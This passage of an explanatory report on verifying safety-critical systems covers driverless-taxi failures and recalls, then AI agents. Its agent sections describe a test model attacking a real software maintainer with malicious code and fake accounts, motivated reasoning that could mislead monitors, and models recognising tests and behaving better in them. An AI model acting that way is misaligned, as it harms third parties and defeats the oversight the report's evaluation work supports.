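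Perception Simplex can respond only with a full stop. In the new version, the monitor first sends its limits to the driving software and requests another plan, and stops the car only if that plan also fails the check. This should prevent some unnecessary stops. But the guarantee still covers only whether an obstacle is there, not what it is or what it will do next.

### When the fallback causes the harm

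The fallback a system switches to after an alarm can itself be dangerous. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise driverless taxi, which ran over her. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi stopped but classified the crash as a side impact. It then began to pull over, as Cruise had chosen for such crashes. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

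General Motors, which owned Cruise, commissioned an investigation from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors. The car did not detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, so there was little need for it to move. One camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car finally stopped. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track her.

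Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, because a stationary car in traffic can cause another crash. But Cruise's software could not recognise one condition in which pulling over was unsafe. According to NHTSA, the problem could arise after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 units and estimated that all of them had the defect. System-Theoretic Process Analysis could have uncovered the defect before release if analysts had applied it to the command to pull over as carefully as to the command to brake, since a person under the car is an obvious reason not to move.

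A car that stays where it is whenever it is in doubt can also cause danger, as a power cut showed on 20 December 2025 in San Francisco, where the Cruise accident had happened. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that this had worked in smaller power cuts. This time nearly a third of the city lost power. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully, but so many requested confirmation at once that the remote workers fell behind.

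A backlog like this can grow quickly. Suppose remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute. Hardly any car waits when 30 requests arrive each minute, but at 60 the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait 15 minutes for an answer. Each car's request may be reasonable, but the power cut made hundreds of cars send requests at the same time.

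Waymo (2026) gave details in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. Requests rose sharply at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. (SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 taxis stalled, but that is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.)

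Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed this. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that stopped cars also blocked one another, so remote workers may need to release them in a particular order. That is hard if the system treats each car as independent. Testers have to simulate the whole fleet, the remote workers and the city's traffic together to verify such a fallback.

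Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer of them. These changes address power cuts but not necessarily other events that would affect many cars at once. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote workers it has for each car. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate how large an emergency the fleet could handle.

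## Verifying AI agents built on language models

A driverless taxi does one job on roads its makers can at least describe, whereas an AI agent does whatever its user asks. The agent consists of a language model, which is a program that writes text, and software tools that turn some of this text into actions, such as sending an email, editing a file or paying a bill. A user might tell an agent to get a refund for a cancelled flight and then leave it to work for an hour.

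### Which methods carry over

Nobody can list all the operating conditions of an AI agent built on a language model. A message of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take 50,000<sup>1,000</sup> forms, a number with 4,699 digits. Most would be nonsense, but the agent also reads emails, web pages and error messages that strangers wrote. Testers can still divide requests into classes, as they do with speed and rainfall, but one request may not represent its whole class. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that the phrasing of a request affects how sycophantic a model's answer is.

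An agent's notes are also an operating condition. On a long task, the agent runs out of room for its full record, so it writes a summary and continues from that. A mistake in the summary then affects everything that follows.

Requirements are harder to check as well. A tester can measure whether an agent spent more than £200, but must judge whether it pestered the airline. Testers often give such judgements to another language model, which itself needs checking. The agent's output is also partly random, so it may handle a request well today and badly tomorrow.

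Proof still works for limits that code outside the model enforces. Suppose a firm lets an agent pay invoices only through a small program that caps each day's total at £10,000. If the total so far is £T, the program makes a payment of £x only when T + x is at most 10,000, so the total can never exceed the limit, whatever the model writes. This design resembles the Simplex architecture. But the program does not check whether an invoice is genuine, so the agent could still pay a fraudster £10,000 every day.

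### Rare by chance or by condition

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a customer's records once in every ten million tasks. The chance that 10,000 independent tests all miss this is (1 − 10<sup>−7</sup>)<sup>10,000</sup>, or 99.9%, but the agent will make this error about 100 times in a billion tasks. By the zero-failure bound, 10,000 clean tests show only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, which would allow up to 300,000 wrongful deletions in a billion tasks. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million takes about 30 million clean tests.

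Two different agents could have this failure rate. The first has the same tiny chance of deleting the records in every task. Its failure is unpredictable, although testers could estimate the rate by running a single task many millions of times. The second deletes the records whenever a customer's name contains a certain odd sequence of characters, which happens in one task in ten million. Its failure is predictable but unchecked, like the flaw in Java's Math.abs. Testers would find it by running one task with such a name, but not by repeating a task with a name that lacks the sequence.

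Real agents probably fall between these two, with most requests carrying almost no risk and a few carrying much more. Testers can look for the risky ones by running each request many times instead of once.

### Forecasting from the worst test results

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a forecasting method that uses differences between prompts in how likely they are to produce an unwanted behaviour. The method measures this probability, p, for each test prompt. Two prompts can both pass a single test even if p is one in a trillion for the first and one in 10,000 for the second. The forecast depends on how quickly the highest values of p rise as the number of prompts grows.

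The method converts each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n reaches. The mathematics of extreme values suggests that, for many kinds of data, Q(n) approaches a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of n:

Q(n) = k ln n + c

The group finds k and c by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extends the line to the number of prompts expected in real use. The formula p = e<sup>−e<sup>−Q(n)</sup></sup> converts the result back into a probability.

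Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest probability is 10<sup>−6</sup> and the highest is 10<sup>−4</sup>. About one prompt in 100 reaches the first level and one in 1,000 reaches the second. If the scores lie on a straight line, every tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here by a third:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Probability for the worst prompt |
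|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failures. But the worst of a million prompts would probably cause a failure within a few dozen attempts.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It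 also underestimated the probability in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

The group also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The researchers forecast how many of 100,000 sets of standing instructions would lead to such a choice, using only samples in which none did. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while the bell-curve method was off by a factor of more than 12,000. The group's forecasts were accurate enough to be useful for events that the tests never produced, but the model only answered multiple-choice questions and did not use tools.

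The forecast assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in real use. That assumption fails if users find new purposes for an agent or attackers adapt to it. The tests must also have reached the part of the distribution where the line is straight, and a line through only ten points is sensitive to which prompts were sampled. The forecast could also miss an isolated trigger completely. If no test included the odd customer name, the name would not affect the ten highest scores or the forecast based on them.

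Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for use up to about a thousand times larger than the test, but extrapolating from 1,000 tests to a billion tasks would require forecasting for use a million times larger. Measuring p is also harder for agents. Most of the experiments looked for one particular output, whose probability a language model can calculate in a single pass. An agent can reach the same harmful result through many sequences of actions, so testers would have to run each task repeatedly. Jones and colleagues used repeated sampling for ordinary written answers, with 100 to 500 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts, and the forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5. Repeating hour-long tasks that many times would be very expensive.

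### An attack on a real software project

A test in July 2026 showed how an agent can misbehave in a condition that nobody had examined. UK AISI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations.

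In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer never accepted it, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the attack caused no real-world harm.

The instructions were partly to blame. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the instructions for some challenges also prohibited access to the network that the intended solution required. Mythos 5 tried to access the network anyway in 7 of 10 runs with such instructions. Setting requirements that no system can meet is a failure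 of validation. Still, most human professionals would have reported the contradiction, and would not have needed a rule against attacking third parties.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK AISI replayed the worst run, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. The researchers edited the agent's summary of its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. The agent then continued for up to 50 turns with simulated tools, so it could not harm anybody. In separate runs, the researchers asked it directly whether the attack was within scope and whether it would harm a real person.

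With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and harmful. But with 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The attack in the replayed condition was predictable, but nobody had checked for it. Anyone who tried that condition would have seen it, since it occurred in all 25 runs, which implies with 95% confidence a rate above 88%. Chance matters more when the summary forbids the attack. Nobody can predict which runs will go wrong, and 25 runs narrow the rate only to between about 3% and 31%.

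The replays also show that questioning a model is a poor substitute for watching it work. A tester who only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have concluded that it knew not to attack. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in conditions where they said an attack would hurt somebody. But the result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and behaviour was clear in only three models.

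Mythos 5 often answered that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons did not establish this. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Another was that the date was 2026, although that was the real date. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded completing tasks too strongly, but they could not test this because they had no details of the training.

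Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In a similar incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the attack because the model's written reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A monitor that ignored the reasoning would avoid this problem, but most of its alarms may be false if attacks are rare. Blocking outside connections would have stopped this attack whatever the model wrote, and UK AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

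Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic considered it about as serious as an earlier case, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during another test. Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models misbehave much less. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, but UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test.

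### When a model recognises a test

To find out whether the attack was an isolated case, UK AISI built 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent could attack somebody outside its task. Järviniemi and colleagues counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target, and looked at the models' written reasoning to see why they stopped short in other runs:

| Model | Runs in which it tried | Main reason stated for stopping short |
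|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
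| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two scores of 0% are not equally reassuring. If GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because it could not find a way through, it might attack where the way is easier. Opus 5.5 stated better reasons, but the newer Anthropic models also noted much more often that they might be in a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. (The researchers used Opus 5 both to run the simulations and to classify the results, so its own low score deserves some extra caution.)

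Using test results to predict how a system will behave in use assumes that it behaves the same way in both. Volkswagen broke this assumption by programming diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it, which became public in 2015. A language model can do the same without anyone deliberately programming it to, because it can learn the signs of a test from its training.

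Suppose an agent does harm in 5% of certain tasks in real use, but recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those. If a tester runs 300 tests, the agent behaves as it would in use in only 30 of them. The chance that all 30 are clean is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or 21%. Without recognition, the chance of 300 clean tests would be about one in five million. Because only 30 of the tests are informative, 300 clean results show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, though a tester unaware of the recognition might conclude that it is below 1%. If the agent recognised every test, it would pass them all, however many the tester ran.

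Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. An agent might attack a target only because it has correctly identified the target as simulated, and might not attack real people. This makes GPT-6 Astra's 32% hard to interpret, since its reasoning in 89% of runs included a statement that the tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to treat such attacks as important evidence. Models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. In the July incident, Mythos 5 labelled a real person as simulated, and OpenAI has found statements about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use of a model, where the work was real.

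More realistic tests should help, but they are hard to build. When UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed test environment, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite precautions. Monitoring real work avoids the problem of agents recognising tests, but it catches some failures only after they occur. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely as an agent. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, partly because long tasks are hard to test in so short a time.

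### Proving safety relative to a model of the world

A proof would avoid the problem of test recognition because it covers every case in its model, whether or not the AI can tell a test from real use. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed building AI systems around such proofs. The group includes Omohundro, who had argued for provably safe systems years earlier, and Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification within that world model. Where certainty is impossible, the proof can put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

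Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir, and the specification is that the reservoir must never overflow. In the world model, at most 50 cubic metres of water flow in every second, and open gates always release at least that much, so the reservoir can gain at most 180,000 cubic metres in an hour. If a simple program checks the level every hour and lets the AI keep the gates closed only when there is room for more than that, the reservoir never overflows. The proof holds for any decision the AI makes and doesn't require a weather forecast.

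Critics object that no world model is accurate enough to rule out the harms people fear most from advanced AI. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the physical world is too complex to model, and its present state too hard to measure, for strong guarantees about what an AI will do in it. Even the reservoir has this problem, because a storm could bring in 80 cubic metres a second. An agent that writes emails is much harder to model, since any harm depends on how readers react, which nobody has equations to predict.

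Supporters reply that a world model need not be complete or exact. It can give ranges instead of predictions, as the reservoir model does, and include only what matters to the specification. Monitors can compare the world with the model and switch to a fallback when the two differ, for instance by opening the gates as soon as the inflow exceeds 50 cubic metres a second. Engineers can also begin with narrow uses where good models exist.

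This reply is convincing for reservoirs but much less so for emails. A range wide enough to include every possible reaction to an email would include harmful ones, so the verifier would reject almost every message. A narrower range would let the agent work, but the proof would then depend on a guess about how people will react.

The July incident also shows why it matters who writes the world model. If a world model represented everybody on the internet as a simulated part of the test, a verifier could correctly prove from it that the attack on the maintainer would harm no real person. An agent that helped to write its own world model might introduce that mistake. A specification that allowed connections only to a fixed list of machines would have prevented the attack without needing a model of people.

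## Deciding on release and re-verifying after failures

Before a system enters service, somebody has to decide whether the tests, simulations, proofs and monitors together justify releasing it. Makers of dangerous systems often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They split a broad claim into narrower ones, give evidence for each and state the assumptions behind that evidence.

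In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm, a folding sign on its side, extended. Suppose a company claims that its driverless car will stop for such a bus and stay stopped until the signals end. Its safety case might include this:

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the bus and its signals | 50,000 labelled camera recordings | Buses in other cities look similar |
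| The car stops in time | 3,000 simulated encounters without a failure | The simulated brakes behave like real ones |
| The car stays stopped until the signals end | The same 3,000 encounters | No other function tells the car to move |

By the zero-failure bound, 3,000 encounters without a failure support a failure rate below one in 1,000, provided that they resemble real encounters. A reviewer then looks for ways the main claim could be false even if all the evidence is correct. If each simulation ends when the car stops, a car that stops and then drives off would pass, so nothing supports the last row. The company may have run the simulations on software it has since replaced. If a remote worker can tell the car to proceed, the case also needs a claim about what happens when that worker is wrong.

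UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles. It lists topics and common mistakes for the safety case to address, so reviewers can spot omissions more easily. It also calls for measurements after release that could prove a claim in the safety case wrong. For the school bus, this could be the number of times a car moves off while the stop arm is out, divided by the number of stopped buses it meets.

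*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) explains how Waymo argues that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. The argument covers hazards from the design of the equipment, the car's driving behaviour and the running of the service. The paper doesn't publish all the evidence, so outsiders can't check how thoroughly Waymo had examined the conditions in which its cars later failed. In its September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems, the US Defense Department treats assurance cases, which can cover properties other than safety, as one of the testers' tools and expects testing to continue after a system enters service.

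### The safety case for the Nimrod

An author who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to collect evidence that it is. The best-known example involves the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe next to a fuel tank. The pipe was part of the original design, and the Royal Air Force had added mid-air refuelling later, in the 1980s.

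In the years before the fire, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up a safety case for the Nimrod with the Ministry of Defence, which was the best chance anyone had to notice the pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). People assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was safe anyway, and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE handed over its part with more than 40% of the hazards still open and more than 30% unclassified.

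Nancy Leveson, who developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, has argued that the safety case format encourages this kind of confirmation bias. She recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe, and she found little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. A defender can reply that the same bias affects checklists and test reports, and that a written argument at least gives critics something specific to attack. The Nimrod safety case supports both sides to some extent. A critical reader could have found the hazards whose analysis was unfinished, but nobody with enough authority read the documents critically.

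Haddon-Cave recommended calling the document a "risk case" and making it short, easy to understand and written by the people who run the system. Renaming it probably achieves little by itself. A more promising remedy is to record the reasons for doubting each claim and the evidence that would remove each doubt. In the school-bus example, an engineer could write "another function may tell the car to move" beside the last claim. The doubt would stay open until someone had listed every such function and tested each one against a stopped bus. An independent reviewer can then count the open doubts, and this record is harder to turn into a formality than a list of reassuring test results.

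### Four recalls and their numbers

Waymo's recent recalls show what happens when a released system fails in conditions its makers should have covered. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the road safety regulator, NHTSA, and repair the defect. Waymo owns its taxis and can update them remotely, so its recalls don't involve garage visits.

| Filed | Recall | Vehicles | Failure | Remedy described in the filings or reports |
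|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 25E084 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Software, installed in November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 26E026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flood water | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy in development |
| June 2026 | 26E035 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software, installed in June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 26E086 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, with a final remedy in development |

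Each recall's vehicle count includes all the cars within its scope that ran the affected software, not just those that misbehaved, so the counts rise partly because the fleet has grown. News reports sometimes confuse the counts from different recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871 vehicles for the November recalls, which is the June figure. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488.

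### School buses

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo taxi in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus that was letting children off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove across the front of the bus near the children and along its other side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA had only one media report, but Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency considered other such incidents highly likely and opened an investigation.

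Waymo explained the cause in the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software had features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses, and these had not produced the fault before. Then a release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the road. This was a feature interaction, in which two sensible behaviours, stopping for school buses and making way for them, conflicted.

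The condition was easy to foresee, because school buses stop every weekday in the cities where Waymo operates and the law defines what drivers must do. It is less clear whether Waymo had tested for it, because the filing doesn't describe the tests for the August release. Perhaps nobody repeated the school-bus tests after the prediction software changed, or the tests didn't reproduce whatever made the software predict that the bus would move. A simulated bus that only stands still with its lights on might never trigger the fault.

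Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts.

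On 12 January 2026, a car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and asked a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation board, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus and that nobody crashed.

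The November repair stopped the software from prioritizing a clear road over school-bus signals, but a wrong answer from a remote assistant could still cause the same violation. Waymo had reason to check for this, because NHTSA's first question in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent 40 days earlier, was how remote assistance decides whether a car may proceed past a stopped school bus.

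In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query to check whether a remedy had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives the number of vehicles as 2,895. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the incidents in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, but kept the total confidential.

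This sounds worse than it may be, because the period after the repair was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete. Between then and the query there were about 50 weeks, of which perhaps 36 were school weeks. At an unchanged weekly rate, 36 incidents out of 45, or 80%, would have come after the repair, even if the fleet had not grown. If the true share was 55%, the weekly rate fell by about 70%. If it was 90%, the rate more than doubled. "A majority" fits both. (The calculation assumes that all the earlier incidents date from those nine weeks, and that people reported incidents equally often throughout.)

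Any incident after the repair still shows that the wider problem remained. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to catch the car, and the first event that Waymo later linked to the fault had not led to one. Part of the period also fell in the summer holidays.

The Texas request to suspend service around schools for a few hours a day looks reasonable in hindsight. It would have disrupted service far less than withdrawing the cars completely, and the suspension could have lasted until Waymo had counted enough encounters with stopped buses using the new software. A flaw shared by a whole fleet is a different risk from a few careless drivers, because every car can make the same mistake. That supports the suspension even though some passengers would have switched to human drivers, who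 also pass stopped buses, as five did in Austin.

NHTSA is also investigating a Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. NHTSA says the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Children hidden by parked vehicles are an even more obvious condition to test than stopped buses. However, the accident doesn't by itself show that the car failed, because a child can run out too late for any car to stop.

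### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. On faster roads, Waymo's software could slow for such water without stopping.

The engineers had foreseen floods, since the software detected them, but its response failed. The filing does not establish whether the software broke its requirement or followed a bad one. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, so someone may have judged that slowing was enough. In that case, the car could have passed every verification test, and the mistake was in validation. If the requirement was to stop, a single simulated flood on a 40 mph road might have exposed the fault.

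Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD). It added weather-related restrictions and changed its maps to keep cars away from fast roads with a higher risk of flooding. This reduces the danger immediately but doesn't show that the software can handle floodwater, and a car that reached it would presumably still drive on. The protection also depends on accurate forecasts and maps. It should work well when heavy rain is forecast and a road is known to flood, but it could miss flooding from a burst water main, which can happen under any road on a dry day.

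In May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required the company to describe one in an amended report. A sensible final remedy would make the car stop or turn round before water it cannot cross. It would need to be tested with vehicles close behind the car, because the new stops could cause collisions on fast roads.

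### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, according to Knutsson, in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. The first recall over construction zones came seven months later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the incidents:

- In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones that had been on the road authority's schedule. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its information about closures.
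- In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars on 18 May drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

The company gave two causes, which could occur together. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Freeway construction is routine, so the condition was foreseeable. Waymo's April measures seem to have focused on learning about closures in advance, which does not help when a car treats a gap between cones as a way round a hazard.

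The June remedy was broader. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards and made a car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also arranged for remote workers to give more help to cars that entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June.

The incursions started again in the autumn. Rivers reports that the next recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. There were no collisions or injuries. (The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an incursion by three cars to 5 November, but the recall documents and most accounts fit 9 November better.) Soon afterwards, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

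California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesman explained that the incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, and that the cars were an "imminent hazard" to people working in the closed lanes. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo later halted freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it.

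These incidents show that the June remedy solved at most part of the problem. Nobody outside the company knows how many closed lanes its cars passed correctly over the summer. Waymo's good crash record is little reassurance, because its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways and a car can enter a closed lane many times before it hits anybody.

On the same day as the closed-lane recall, Waymo filed another about people who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before its view of the officer was temporarily blocked. This too was foreseeable, because large vehicles often block a driver's view. A test in which the officer stays visible would miss the failure. Waymo finished installing that correction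 on 6 November, days before the car on the freeway tried to pass the police. The two failures may have different causes, but both involve police directing traffic. If a repair were aimed only at hand signals at junctions, the freeway failure would remain untested.

### Re-verifying the repaired system

After a failure, the operator should restrict use first, because investigating takes time. Waymo did this within a day for the flooded road and after the May incursions. In the autumn, however, it halted freeway driving nationwide only after California had acted. Eight incidents in little more than five weeks, and a recall for the same kind of failure four months earlier, should have been enough for it to act sooner. Until engineers know the cause, the restriction should cover the whole activity, such as freeway driving. Then they can narrow it to the conditions that lead to the failure.

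Engineers then need to reproduce the failure by replaying the recorded drive in a simulator with the software that failed. The simulated car should fail as well. If it doesn't, the simulation leaves out something important, and a pass with the new software is little evidence that the problem is fixed. For the Austin incident, the replay has to include the question to the remote worker and the wrong answer. In its letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for this kind of material, including video from at least 30 seconds before a violation until 30 seconds after it, the software version, any remote assistance and the car's predictions about other road users.

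A successful replay establishes that the repair works for one drive. To cover a class of conditions, engineers list what could vary. For a stopped school bus, they might choose:

- whether the car approaches from behind, from the front or from a side street (three values);
- whether the road has two lanes or more (two);
- whether other drivers wait or pass the bus (two);
- whether another priority vehicle is waiting behind the car (two);
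- whether the bus is still or creeping forward (two);
- whether a remote worker answers correctly, wrongly or not at all (three).

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 144 combinations, few enough to test them all. With 100 random variations of each, the engineers need 14,400 simulated encounters. The combinations include the side street in Atlanta and the wrong answer in Austin. Each run must continue until the signals end, to test whether the car stays stopped.

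The class can also extend beyond school buses. By Waymo's account, a rule about making way outweighed a rule about staying put in the bus incidents, and avoiding other hazards outweighed staying out of a closed lane in the May incursions. Together, these explanations suggest asking which of the car's aims can override something it must never do. If Waymo had worked through that question after the first school-bus incidents, it might have considered lanes closed by cones, though this is easier to see in hindsight. The question takes little effort to ask, and engineers can answer much of it by going through the functions that can command the car to move.

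Every repair needs tests for side effects, because the school-bus fault began as a side effect of a change to prediction. Engineers can run the old and new software on the same recordings and examine each case where they act differently. If 10,000 encounters with buses, ambulances and fire engines produce 200 differences, people can review all of them. Some should be improvements, but others might show a car failing to clear the way for an ambulance because a school bus is parked nearby.

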